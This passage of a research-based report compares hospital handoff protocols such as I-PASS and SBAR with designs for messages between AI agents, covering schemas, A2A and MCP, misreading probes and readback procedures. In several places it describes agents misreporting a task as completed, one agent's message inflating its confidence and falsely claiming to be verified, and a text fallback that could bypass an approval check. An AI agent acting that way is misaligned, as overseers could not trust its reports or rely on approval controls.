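| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 percent. Preventable adverse events fell by 30 percent, or about one fewer for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took no longer, and residents spent about as much time with patients as before.

The effect varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of the others they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that could have been due to chance. The two hospitals with the highest initial rates, both above 50 per 100, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop in the number of errors. Without those two, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, a reduction of 13 percent. An unusually high rate often falls somewhat without any intervention, so 13 percent may be a better guide for a typical hospital.

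After the programme was introduced, diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not change significantly. This pattern is plausible because the next doctor can learn what to look for from a good handoff, but a handoff does little to prevent a slip in writing a prescription.

In 2023 Starmer and colleagues published a follow-up study of the programme in 32 hospitals, this time including doctors who treat adults. The doctors reported about half as many handoff-related adverse events as before. Doctors who have just taken part in a campaign to improve handoffs may judge them more favourably, so their reports are weaker evidence than the chart reviews in the nine-hospital trial.

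Studies of other groups have shown better handoffs more often than better patient health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handoffs. Eight of nine handoff elements were still better 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions did not change significantly. Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture*, extended I-PASS to 567 staff physicians at a children's hospital. The physicians' handoff score in a safety survey, which measured opinions rather than errors, rose from 46 to 54 percent.

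### The federal verdict

AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of safety practices, rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate, and the evidence for SBAR as low. It concludes that I-PASS "probably" improves patients' outcomes and that SBAR "may". *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the review, gives the same ratings. The reviewers looked for evidence on 12 handoff tools and found more than one study for only these two.

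Most of the I-PASS studies compared results before and after a change, so the reviewers started their rating at "low". They raised it to "moderate" partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit, and partly because similar methods have helped in other fields, such as air travel. But the case for standard phraseology in aviation rests mainly on how accidents happened, with few before-and-after measurements, so the comparison with aviation adds less certainty than it might seem to.

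McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence for I-PASS. The evidence that it helps patients comes almost entirely from its developers, and two randomised trials found no significant effect on patients. However, those trials used outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which handoffs affect only slightly, so they could easily have missed a real reduction in errors. Other hospitals may also have left out parts of the training.

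McCarthy and colleagues also describe a review of 28 controlled studies of how well people learn SBAR. Large improvements appeared only in classrooms, while those in clinical settings were small to moderate. Ten of the studies measured clinical outcomes, but none of them checked whether staff were using SBAR properly. If patients did no better, a reader could not tell whether SBAR had failed or staff had not used it properly.

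### Whether the form caused the improvement

In a before-and-after study, a general trend can look like the effect of a programme. Hospitals were working on many safety problems in the early 2010s, so errors might have fallen without I-PASS. The hospitals in the nine-hospital trial started the programme at different times, so a single event was unlikely to have affected all of them at the same stage. But the main analysis compared the periods before and after the programme without adjusting for calendar date, so a steady yearly improvement would still have made I-PASS look more effective.

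Starmer and colleagues point out that non-preventable adverse events did not change. This makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier or that the nurses searched less thoroughly. It is weaker evidence against a general improvement in safety, which would also reduce preventable harm without changing non-preventable events. The physicians who classified the incidents did not know which period they came from, but the research nurses did, and might have searched differently without meaning to.

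Handoffs also improved at the three hospitals without a significant reduction in errors, so better handoffs may not be the whole cause of the reductions elsewhere. Starmer and colleagues suggest that too few patients, uneven use of the programme or differences in how hospitals found errors might explain the result.

Even if the programme worked, the trial cannot show how much the form contributed, as Starmer and colleagues acknowledge. A German trial described by AHRQ comes closer to testing a form without the training. In intensive care units, 61 physicians received tablets and brief instructions and used the ISBAR3 checklist at shift changes. In comparison periods they used the same tablets with an unrelated checklist. Across 1,038 admissions, the trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. The two versions of the federal review contradict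 each other on patients' early organ-failure scores, a secondary result. AHRQ says the scores were better with ISBAR3, while McCarthy and colleagues say they were worse.

Other reviews also suggest that the training matters. Allen-Dicker and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of handoffs between hospital physicians, six of them randomised. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. None of the four studies that measured deaths found a significant reduction. Studies that combined a new structure with education reported improvements more often than those that tried only one, although few studies did both. *Clinical handover and handoff in healthcare* (Desmedt, Ulenaers and colleagues, 2020), a review of 19 earlier reviews, found that individual feedback on handoffs often accompanied large reductions in errors.

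Supervision may matter as much as formal teaching. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a before-and-after audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, describes brief daily reminders and senior doctors who openly backed the form. Junior doctors presented their patients while more senior colleagues listened and asked for clarification on the spot, which the audit suggests helped receivers give better syntheses. The successful studies did not test the five fields without supervision.

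### The share of serious events blamed on communication

Articles about SBAR and I-PASS often begin with the claim that communication failures cause most serious harm in hospitals. The claim usually comes from the Joint Commission's statistics on sentinel events, its term for the most serious incidents. Hospitals report most of these voluntarily after investigating them. The percentage has changed over the years, and writers have applied it to different kinds of events. *SBAR Method for Improving Well-Being in the Internal Medicine Unit*, for example, applies a figure of 80 percent to "all adverse events". Medical Protection's *Recording essential information* quotes a very different figure, taken from a 2007 document by a World Health Organization centre.

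| Where the figure appears | Share | What it is a share of | Role of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonard and colleagues | over 70% | 2,455 sentinel events | Primary root cause |
| Haig and colleagues | 65% | Sentinel events | A contributing factor |
| Starmer and colleagues | two in three | Sentinel events | A contributing factor |
| Müller and colleagues | over 60% | Hospital adverse events that the Joint Commission reviewed | A contributing factor |
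| *SBAR Method for Improving Well-Being* | 80% | All adverse events | A factor |
| McCarthy and colleagues | 30% | Malpractice claims against US hospitals | At least partly responsible |
| Medical Protection | 11% | Preventable events that caused permanent disability in Australia | The cause |

Calling something a "primary root cause" is a much stronger claim than calling it a "contributing factor". An investigation can list several contributing factors for one event, and almost any accident involving a team will include something that somebody could have said more clearly. The sentinel events are also a small and unrepresentative set, so the share found among them does not apply to all patient harm.

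None of the figures in the table is specific to handoffs. They include misheard orders, missing notes and disagreements between colleagues, and a perfect handoff would prevent only some of these. The nine-hospital trial gives a better idea of what a handoff programme might achieve, because reviewers counted all the errors they could find, and these fell by 23 percent.

### The case for an open conversation

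Another objection to standardised handoffs is that they give the receiver only a passive role, when the receiver may be the best person to find a mistake. A day doctor who settled on a diagnosis in the morning may have spent the whole shift fitting new facts to it. A night doctor who asks why the patient still has a fever might overturn the diagnosis, but no form has a field for an unexpected question. Filling in every field can also make a handoff seem complete, so both doctors stop looking for what is missing.

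Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Desmedt and colleagues list poor listening and divided attention among the leading causes of bad handoffs, and a form for the sender fixes neither. They also list problems with standardisation among the barriers. *Microlearning for patient safety* notes that structured briefings can seem slow under stress, and that people may tire of them when the right action is already obvious. Someone tired of the format might read the fields aloud without thinking about them.

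Supporters can reply that I-PASS gives the receiver a turn to speak, which an unstructured handoff does not guarantee. Haig and colleagues report that the Joint Commission's 2006 requirement for standardised handoffs also called for an opportunity to ask questions. In the nine-hospital trial, readback by the receiver became significantly more common at every hospital. Diagnostic errors also fell, which would be unlikely if the form had stopped doctors from questioning each other.

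Still, the trial did not test the objection directly. Starmer and colleagues counted a readback as present if the receiver gave most of it and needed only a small correction. They did not count how often receivers asked questions or found mistakes, so a night doctor who accurately summarised a wrong diagnosis could score full marks.

Allen-Dicker and colleagues summarise a randomised trial among surgical residents that compared a focused handoff, averaging 6.7 minutes, with a more structured, formal one, averaging 20.6 minutes. Patients in the formal group went home about 0.4 days sooner, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths or adverse events.

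Hospitals can reduce the conflict by letting the people who use a form decide what goes in it. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016) found in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* that emergency doctors accepted most of I-PASS but wanted the summary to include where the patient would probably go next. At Kaiser's Orange County hospital, surgical teams wrote their own briefing, in which the surgeon spoke first and the others then said what they needed to know. The nurses wanted to know whether the surgeon was on call. Surgeons who had worked with them for years had not realised how much this mattered to the nurses, who had to keep answering an on-call surgeon's pager during the operation.

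## Wording messages between AI agents

ICAO prescribes the wording of routine instructions, while I-PASS prescribes which facts a handoff must contain and leaves the wording to the doctor. Designers of multi-agent systems can use either approach. They can also have software reject any message that departs from the required form, much as data link limits controllers to a menu of preset messages.

### Four ways to word a delegation

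*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system in which one agent tells another to "prioritise urgent cases". One model may take "urgent" to mean severe symptoms, while another takes it to mean that time is short. Suppose a clinic's intake agent sends this instruction to a scheduling agent, which has to put 40 callback requests in order. The scheduling agent could start with a patient who has chest pain or with one whose prescription runs out tonight, depending on how it reads "urgent". The system's designers could have the intake agent word the instruction in any of four ways.

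| Form | What the intake agent sends |
|---|---|
| Free text | "Please prioritise urgent cases." |
| Free text with required contents | "Put today's 40 callback requests in order, with the most severe symptoms first. If two are equally severe, put the longer wait first. Return all 40 request numbers. Don't change any appointments. List requests that mention no symptoms separately, for a nurse." |
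| Schema | task: order_requests; list: today; sort_by: symptom_severity; tie_break: longest_wait; output: request_numbers; change_appointments: no; if_no_symptoms: list_for_nurse |
| Fixed vocabulary | "ORDER BY SEVERITY, today's list" |

Free text takes no preparation and can express any request, including one that nobody anticipated. But the intake agent can send it without deciding what "urgent" means, so the scheduling agent has to decide.

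Designers might require every delegation to state the task, the meaning of any term that affects the result, the expected output, the limits, and what to do with cases the instruction doesn't cover. The sender then has to settle these points before delegating, but can still explain something unusual. However, the message is longer, and a person or another model has to check it because simple software can't reliably tell whether a paragraph contains a limit.

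A schema, a fixed list of named fields, makes that check easy. Software can reject a message with no "sort_by" field, or with a value that isn't on the permitted list, before it reaches the scheduling agent. But the designers have to work out the fields in advance and keep every agent on the same version.

The fixed vocabulary gives the shortest message because the designers have already defined ORDER BY SEVERITY, including the tie-break and the ban on changing appointments. Pilots learn such definitions in training, but an agent needs the definition in its context window for every job, unless the program that carries out the command contains it. Without the definition, the agent will probably read the phrase as ordinary English. A fixed vocabulary also covers only routine jobs.

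Designers can combine these forms, for example by putting the limits in a schema and the explanation in a text field.

### What A2A and MCP standardise

Agents built by different organisations need a shared way to exchange messages. Google released A2A (Agent2Agent) in 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another. Anthropic developed MCP (Model Context Protocol) to connect agents to tools and data.

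*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version of A2A. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a message, and the receiver usually opens a task with an ID and a state, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". The states are a small fixed vocabulary, and "rejected" means roughly the same as UNABLE on the radio. But they describe only the progress of the work, not its content, so the accounts agent that removed the flags from fourteen invoices would have marked its task "completed".

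The instruction itself can be plain text. Ghumare's sample message asks for a driving route to San Francisco's airport and adds "avoid tolls". A2A doesn't specify whether this forbids toll roads or only expresses a preference. The sender also can't inspect the receiver to see how it will interpret the phrase, because A2A hides an agent's model, memory and plans from the agents that send it work. A2A standardizes only the format and handling of messages, though an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* described it as providing "a common language".

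MCP fixes more of the content, because each tool comes with a schema for its inputs. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the July 2026 revision lets designers use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, a standard for describing the form data must take. A designer could require either a patient number or a name and date of birth, and software could reject a request with neither. The tool's description has to explain what "severity" means at a particular clinic, because the protocol doesn't define it. The model reads that description as ordinary text.

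| Protocol | What it fixes | What it leaves to the text |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | How to find and contact an agent, the parts of a message, the states of a task | What the sender wants, and what counts as doing it properly |
| MCP | How to call a tool, the form of its inputs and results | What the tool's fields mean, and when to use the tool |

Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, found the same division in a sample of nine protocols. All the protocols that connect agents to one another carry both conversation and structured data. Two let agents negotiate a schema while working. One of these, Agora, lets agents write a new schema together before exchanging data, so designers don't have to foresee every field. The agents could still agree on a field's name but understand it differently.

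Older protocols for software agents came closer to standard phraseology. KQML, from the early 1990s, had a set of message types such as "ask" and "tell", and its successor, FIPA ACL, built on the same idea. The receiver can tell from the type whether a message is a question or a statement, but the word "urgent" would be just as vague in either.

### Asking a model which task it read

To measure misreading, Yang and colleagues separated it from inability. They define interpretation risk as the probability that a particular receiver interprets a message as asking for a different task than the sender intended. Capability risk is the probability that the receiver fails at a task it has understood. If someone asks "Who designed this building?", a receiver that answers "an architect" has misread the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it but failed to answer correctly.

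The two risks combine as follows, where *r* is the interpretation risk and *c* the capability risk:

*expected loss = cost of sending + (loss from a misreading × r) + (loss from a failure × (1 − r) × c)*

Rewording a message mainly reduces *r*. If *c* is high, the sender needs a more capable receiver or an easier task.

The researchers estimated the first risk with a multiple-choice probe, using 6,629 factual questions as messages and five open-weight models as receivers. The receiver saw a message and chose which of three options matched it: a description of the intended task, a description of a similar but different task, or "none of these/unclear". Each receiver did this six times per message, with different wording and in a different order. In a separate call, the same receiver saw only the message and answered it.

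| Receiver | Wrong choices, all probes | Wrong choices, intended task listed first or second |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The right-hand column excludes probes that listed the intended task last, because Nemotron tended not to choose the last option and failed 24.5 percent of those probes. Even without them, the worst reader made almost four times as many errors as the best.

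Receivers failed much more often because they couldn't do the task than because they misread it. They chose the wrong task in 4.4 percent of probes but answered 59.5 percent of the questions incorrectly, and in most of those cases they had chosen the right task on the probe. About a third of the probe errors came with a correct answer, so a receiver that fails the probe may still do the right task.

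The probe's main weakness is that nobody can see what the receiver understood while it was answering. Showing the receiver two descriptions may also alert it to a distinction it would otherwise have missed. Yang and colleagues checked the probe by having another model judge which task each of about 25,000 answers had addressed. The average probe error was 12.7 percent for answers that addressed the wrong task and 3.4 percent for those that addressed the right one. The link was fairly weak. Given one answer of each kind, the probe would rate the wrong-task answer as riskier about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another test, where receivers had to choose an operation on a table, assuming that they always chose the intended one predicted their behaviour better than the probe did.

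### The repair that helped every receiver

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by rewriting the messages. They learned which features of the wording, such as a long question or an unstated output, were associated with probe errors. They gave a language model the riskiest features of each message, and it wrote four new versions. A separate check rejected versions that changed the task, and the sender either picked the remaining version with the lowest predicted risk or kept the original.

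On 1,579 new questions, this cut the probe error rate from 4.16 to 2.31 percent, a 44 percent reduction, or about one fewer error per 54 probes. Rewriting for general clarity lowered it only to 3.85 percent. The share of wrong answers fell only from 59.3 to 58.3 percent, as expected when most failures come from inability.

Most of the gain came from telling the receiver what kind of output to give. Nearly all the changed messages kept the original question and added a line such as "Give the name of the architect." Failing to state the output was the riskiest feature of a message for all five receivers. Errors fell for each of them, by 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points. General rewrites nearly always left the output unstated. Telling the sender which model would receive the message made almost no difference.

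A sender can therefore apply this repair without knowing which agent will read the message. The researchers tested a fixed rule, "keep the question and add a line stating the output", on three of the receivers. Errors fell from 3.45 to 2.47 percent, slightly lower than the 2.61 percent they got by choosing among guided rewrites according to predicted risk. With Nemotron included, on a smaller set of questions, choosing by predicted risk did better (3.01 percent errors, against 3.21 for the fixed rule).

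The test was well suited to this repair because the wrong option always differed from the right one in the kind of output, such as a person's name or a profession. But adding "return 40 request numbers" to "prioritise urgent cases" would not tell the scheduling agent what "urgent" means. The broader lesson is probably that the sender should state whichever detail separates the intended task from its most likely misreading.

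The added line can also mislead. In an earlier version, the rewriter borrowed words such as "kind" and "attribute" from the researchers' descriptions of the tasks. gpt-oss took these words literally and chose the wrong task. On one type of question, its error rate was 2.65 percentage points higher than with the original messages. Designers who put their own technical terms into a schema run the same risk.

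### When a query is worth its cost

Sometimes the best wording depends on who will read it, so a sender might want to learn more about the receiver first. Yang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to ask:

*net value of a query = lowest expected loss now − expected loss after choosing the best message for each possible reply − cost of the query*

The sender asks only if the result is positive. Suppose it has two wordings and thinks the receiver is equally likely to be model A or model B. These are the chances that each model misreads each wording:

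| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Wording 2 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Without a query, the sender should use wording 2 and accept a 6 percent risk of misreading. If a query revealed the model, the sender would use wording 1 for A and wording 2 for B, for an average risk of 4 percent. The query is worth asking if this reduction of 2 percentage points outweighs the drawbacks of asking. But if both models misread wording 2 only 1 percent of the time, the sender would use wording 2 whatever the reply, so the query would be useless even if it identified the model correctly.

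In the experiment, the query was a test question with a known answer. The sender used the receiver's success or failure to help guess which of the five models it was dealing with. Asking the receiver to restate the message, by contrast, tests whether it understands that particular instruction.

Without queries, the probe error was 3.84 percent. The rule called for a query in 18 percent of cases and lowered the error to 3.79 percent, about one fewer error per 2,000 messages. Always asking the most informative question lowered it to 3.80 percent. Even a sender that knew the receiver's identity would have reached 3.77 percent, partly because one wording was best for all five models in half of the questions. On a second set of questions, the improvement could have been due to chance, and slightly fewer tasks succeeded.

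The gain is too small to justify building such a system for these tasks, but the reasoning behind the rule applies more widely. Yang and colleagues warn that if agents ask for clarification by default, they could flood a large network with queries, as happened in peer-to-peer search. Designers can have agents ask only when the answer would change the message.

### What structured messages save

Yang and colleagues compared different wordings of free text. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) compared free text with a schema that has fields for task type, instruction, input and expected output. Three small models did 20 tasks in each format, and a larger model graded the results out of 10.

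| Format | Average tokens | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,215 | 5.54 |
| Plain text inside an A2A-style data structure | 1,128 | 5.47 |
| Schema | 765 | 5.70 |

A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers usually charge by the token. The schema used 37 percent fewer tokens than plain text. Putting the same text inside a data structure saved few tokens, so most of the reduction came from cutting words.

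The difference in quality was not significant, but with so few tasks and such variable scores, the study could have missed a loss of about two points out of ten. Some cuts also removed content. In Prakash's example, the text version asks for a "brief" justification, but the schema version omits "brief" and shortens the customer review that the receiver is supposed to classify. These cuts did no harm, but similar cuts could remove a price limit.

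*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tested whether structured messages help agents relay information reliably. Each of 25 agents held an encrypted message that only another agent could decode. Agents could talk only to their neighbours, so most requests and results had to pass through other agents. In one mode, agents filled in fixed fields to request a decryption, return a result or forward a message. In the other, they wrote free text.

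Compared with fixed fields, free text raised the average success rate for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for the other four. Across the four network layouts, Qwen3.8-27B's average rose from about 83 to 97 percent, while Gemma4-31B's fell from about 94 to 87. GLM-5.2, the largest model, averaged 97 percent with fixed fields and 99 with free text. Each figure comes from only three runs per layout, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

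The effect on the number of messages also varied by model. When the agents formed a chain, Qwen3.6-27B sent about twice as many messages in free text as in fixed fields. GLM-5.2 sent about twice as many in fixed fields, and 45 percent of those were duplicates. Fixed fields helped most clearly with diagnosing communication errors, because software could label messages as misrouted, dropped or duplicated.

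Kostromin and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguity, so each coded message has one correct destination and one correct decoding. The comparison therefore shows how well agents follow a known procedure, but not whether fixed fields prevent misreadings.

### Whether capable models need fixed wording

These results give some support to designers who would let agents write freely. Most of the receivers in Yang's tests rarely misread a question, and stronger models may do so even less often. Free text helped more models than it hurt in CypherMAS. Agents that exchange text also don't have to cope with a noisy, crowded radio frequency. A controller has no time to define words in each instruction, but an agent can add a definition for a few more tokens. Someone also has to design and maintain every schema.

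However, even a capable agent can't work out a decision that the sender never made. "Prioritise urgent cases" doesn't tell the scheduling agent which patients the clinic wants to see first. It may choose a sensible meaning that the clinic didn't intend and produce a convincing list, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Even at Gemma's rate of 2.2 percent, a series of ten messages would have about a one in five chance of containing at least one misreading, if the errors were independent.

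Software can also enforce fixed fields. A payment program can refuse any request with an empty approval field, whereas a sentence about approval works only if the agent heeds it. This is a good reason to put limits on hard-to-undo actions in a schema, even if every agent would have understood them in prose.

For most other work, the evidence favours specifying what a message must contain and leaving the wording free. Adding a missing piece of content helped all five receivers and didn't require a special vocabulary. But none of these three studies compared how often agents misread an ambiguous task in free text, in a schema and in a fixed vocabulary, so they don't settle whether a fixed vocabulary would help.

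### Valid messages that mislead

A schema check tests the form of a message. If the clinic's schema allowed "sort_by: urgency", the message would pass and the scheduling agent would face the same ambiguity as before. More precise values can also be misread. Emergency departments commonly number their triage levels from 1, the most urgent, to 5, while on pain scales a higher number means worse pain. If the intake agent sent "severity: 1" for the patient with chest pain, a scheduling agent that assumed a higher number was worse would put the patient last. The message would still pass the check, because the value is a whole number between 1 and 5.

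Designers can fix this by putting the meaning where the receiver will read it, for example by naming the value "most_severe" or stating the scale's direction in the field's description. They can then test the schema by giving each receiving model a few sample messages and asking it to choose between the intended reading and the most likely wrong one, as in the probe.

A valid field can also contain a false value. Prakash had a model combine the opinions of three agents. Its decisions scored 7.85 out of 10 when it had no information about the agents' reliability, but 6.85 when one agent's answer carried an inflated confidence of 0.99 and was falsely marked as verified. The test had only 15 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Checking the message against a schema would not have caught the problem, because 0.99 is a valid confidence score.

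### When no field fits

Suppose one of the 40 patients is deaf and can't take a phone call, and the schema has no field for this. The intake agent might leave the fact out, or it might raise the patient's severity to attract attention, which would put a false value in a valid field. Pilots switch to plain language when standard phraseology doesn't cover a situation, and agents need a similar option.

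Prakash's protocol requires every agent to accept plain text and switches to it automatically when a message fails its schema. In a simulation of 40 communication failures, all the tasks finished, compared with 35 percent under a protocol with no fallback. The simulation applied the protocols' rules without running real agents, so it shows that the design is consistent but not that the receivers would understand the text.

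Automatically falling back to text also removes the schema's checks just when a message is unusual. If a payment request fails because its approval field is empty, resending it as text would bypass the approval requirement. It would be safer to allow a text field for extra information but still enforce the required fields. An agent that can't fill a required field should stop and ask, and it can use A2A's "input required" state to report that it is waiting.

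Agents may not recognise a bad fit on their own. On the original messages in the rewriting test, receivers chose the wrong task in 3.2 percent of probes and "none of these/unclear" in 0.9 percent. The right description was always available, so "none of these" was never correct, but receivers that went wrong usually chose a specific wrong task rather than saying they were unsure. Designers should define when an agent must stop, such as when a request mentions something that no field covers, and record these cases. If deaf patients keep appearing in the record, for example, the clinic needs a field for how to contact them.

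## Confirming messages between AI agents

Clear wording makes an instruction less likely to be misread, but the sender still can't tell how the receiver has read it. Pilots and nurses use readback to find out. Agents could do the same, but language models seldom check their understanding unless they are made to, so designers have to build readback into the system.

### How seldom models ask

For *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to label each turn in logs of people chatting with OpenAI's models. People asked for or offered clarification in 6 percent of their turns, while the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. The models gave more than the person had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, and the extra content may happen to include what the person meant. They also readily acknowledged instructions, which the researchers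 say gives a false sense of understanding.

A low rate of clarification isn't necessarily a fault. In a third set of conversations, people played the assistant and also clarified in only 2 percent of turns. But users corrected them in 3 percent of user turns, compared with 18 percent for the models. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the human assistants understood more or asked at better moments.

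Later work describes the same habits. According to *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models rarely start to repair a misunderstanding on their own and often assume common ground that doesn't exist. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) suggests that training may be a cause, because if a grader scores each reply separately, a question earns no credit for the better answer it makes possible.

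When two AI agents misunderstand each other, there may be no person in the conversation to object. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents were given related programming tasks in the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of cases, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both tasks. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate.

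In one failed run, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" The other never answered, and both carried on with their own assumptions. In the rare runs where agents divided the work well, both had explicitly confirmed the division. Simply telling agents to ask more questions might not help. Runs with clashing edits had more questions per stated plan than runs without clashes, and Khatua and colleagues see those questions as a symptom of trouble.

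### A readback procedure for agents

Aviation rules require readback only for the items where a mistake would be dangerous. Designers of agents need a similar list, because confirming everything could cause the flood of queries that Yang and colleagues warn about. A reasonable list would include:

- actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers
- instructions that contain a limit, a permission or an approval requirement
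- instructions with a term that could reasonably mean two things
- changes to something the agents have already agreed

A request to look up a price doesn't need a readback if the sender can easily check the result.

Suppose a purchasing agent asks an accounts agent to "clear the flagged invoices before Friday" but hold any over $10,000 for the finance manager. Before acting on any invoice, the accounts agent would restate five things.

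| Item | What the accounts agent writes | What the purchasing agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Remove the flags so that the payment system can pay" | Whether "clear" meant this |
| Object | "Ten invoices, numbers 2201 to 2210" | Whether the whole list of fourteen arrived |
| Limits | "Leave any invoice over $10,000 for the finance manager" | Whether the limit survived intact |
| Stop conditions | "Stop if the payment system reports an error" | Whether other events should also stop the work |
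| First action | "Remove the flag from invoice 2201" | Whether this is a sensible way to begin |

The restatement shows that the receiver has misread "clear" and that four invoices are missing. The stop condition is also too narrow, since the purchasing agent would presumably need the work to stop if an invoice looked fraudulent. The original message didn't mention this, so the readback has led the sender to complete its instruction.

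The first action is especially useful because it is hard to state vaguely. An agent can promise to "handle the invoices appropriately" under almost any interpretation of its instructions, but it has to choose one before it can name the first change it will make. Software can then compare the agent's first tool call with the one it announced and block the call if they differ.

The purchasing agent should compare the restatement with the request it received from a person, not just with its own message. Otherwise it could miss its own error, like a controller who gives the wrong level and then approves an accurate readback of it. If the original request is no longer in the agent's context window, the software should supply it again.

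If something doesn't match, the purchasing agent corrects it and the accounts agent restates the whole instruction. The work stays blocked until the purchasing agent explicitly approves the restatement. Silence should not count as approval, because it could mean the purchasing agent has crashed or run out of time. After two failed attempts, the agents should probably refer the question to a person, since a third attempt is likely to repeat the same confusion.

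### Why copying the message shows little

A verbatim readback exposes misheard words, but text between agents normally arrives as sent. A receiver can repeat "clear the flagged invoices before Friday" word for word without showing how it interpreted the instruction.

Software can detect a truncated message more reliably and with less computation than a readback can. The sender can attach the number of invoices or a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. A program on the receiving end can then check the message without using a model.

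A restatement can also be too close to the original. "I'll get the flagged invoices cleared by Friday" reorders the words but keeps the ambiguous "clear". To be useful, the restatement must replace it with the operation the agent intends to carry out. Designers can require this by asking the agent to state the result it expects, such as "the system will pay these invoices tonight".

A correct restatement is evidence of understanding, but it isn't a direct view of what the model has understood. The agent generates the restatement as text and may later take actions that don't fit it, so the software still has to compare the two.

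### How many misreadings remain

The formula for errors left after a pilot's readback counts only errors that appear in the readback. For agents, it also has to account for misreadings that never show. Let *p* be the chance that the receiver misreads the instruction, *d* the chance that the restatement reveals the misreading, and *h* the chance that the checker notices what the restatement reveals. The procedure catches a misreading only if both of the last two things happen, so:

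*misreadings left per instruction = p × (1 − d × h)*

The inputs below are illustrative. The 5 percent for *p* lies within the 1.7 to 10.7 percent that Yang found for different receivers with a multiple-choice probe, but nobody has measured *d* or *h* for agents.

| Kind of readback | *p* | *d* | *h* | Misreadings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 5% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Good restatement, independent checker | 5% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
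| Good restatement, checker shares the misreading | 5% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6% |

With a verbatim copy, even a perfect checker would leave 4.75 percent, because the copy contains almost nothing that would reveal a misunderstanding. In the last row, the restatement is "remove the flags", but the checker also takes "clear" to mean "remove", so it approves the restatement.

A checker is most likely to share the receiver's misreading when it is a copy of the same model and sees only the same ambiguous message. The sender is more likely to catch the misreading, even if it runs on the same model, as long as it still has the facts that show what the instruction was for. A separate checker needs those facts too. Using a different model for the checker may help, but two different models can still misread the message in the same way.

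Readbacks also add messages and delay. Suppose the checker in the middle row wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct restatements. Out of 1,000 instructions, it would catch 36 of the 50 misreadings and reject about 48 of the 950 correct restatements. Each readback adds two messages, the restatement and the approval, and each correction adds two more. That comes to about 2,170 extra messages, or 60 for every misreading caught. If a message takes five seconds to produce, a readback that needs no correction delays the work by ten seconds, and a chain of six delegations adds a minute.

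Leaving out the false alarms, readback is worthwhile if

*p × d × h × loss from a misreading > cost of the readback*

With the inputs in the middle row, a readback is worthwhile only if the harm from a misreading is at least 28 times the burden of the readback. This ratio is about 82 for a receiver that misreads 1.7 percent of instructions and about 13 for one that misreads 10.7 percent. Paying an invoice by mistake easily does enough harm to justify a readback, but sorting a list of search results badly may not.

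### A model that checks pilots' readbacks

No controlled trial appears to have compared agents that use readback with agents that don't. The closest evidence comes from studies of individual parts of the procedure.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can check readbacks as a controller does. For each exchange, the system retrieves examples with similar instructions, and a small classifier suggests the type of readback. The model then compares what the controller and pilot each intended, along with critical details, explains any mismatch and proposes a correction. On partly synthetic conversations, the system classified 91.05 percent of exchanges correctly and corrected 96.63 percent of the faulty readbacks.

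The first figure isn't a value for *h*, because it covers correct readbacks and unfamiliar exchanges as well as faulty readbacks. False alarms could also be a serious problem. Suppose a checker is right 91 percent of the time about both correct and faulty readbacks, and 10 readbacks in 1,000 are faulty. It would flag about nine faulty readbacks and 89 correct ones, so only one alarm in eleven would be real. A busy controller would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. An agent wouldn't get tired, but every false alarm would require another exchange.

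Deng and colleagues mention the Haneda collision as a reason to automate readback checks, but the crew read back the instruction correctly, so the system would have found no mismatch.

### Asking before answering

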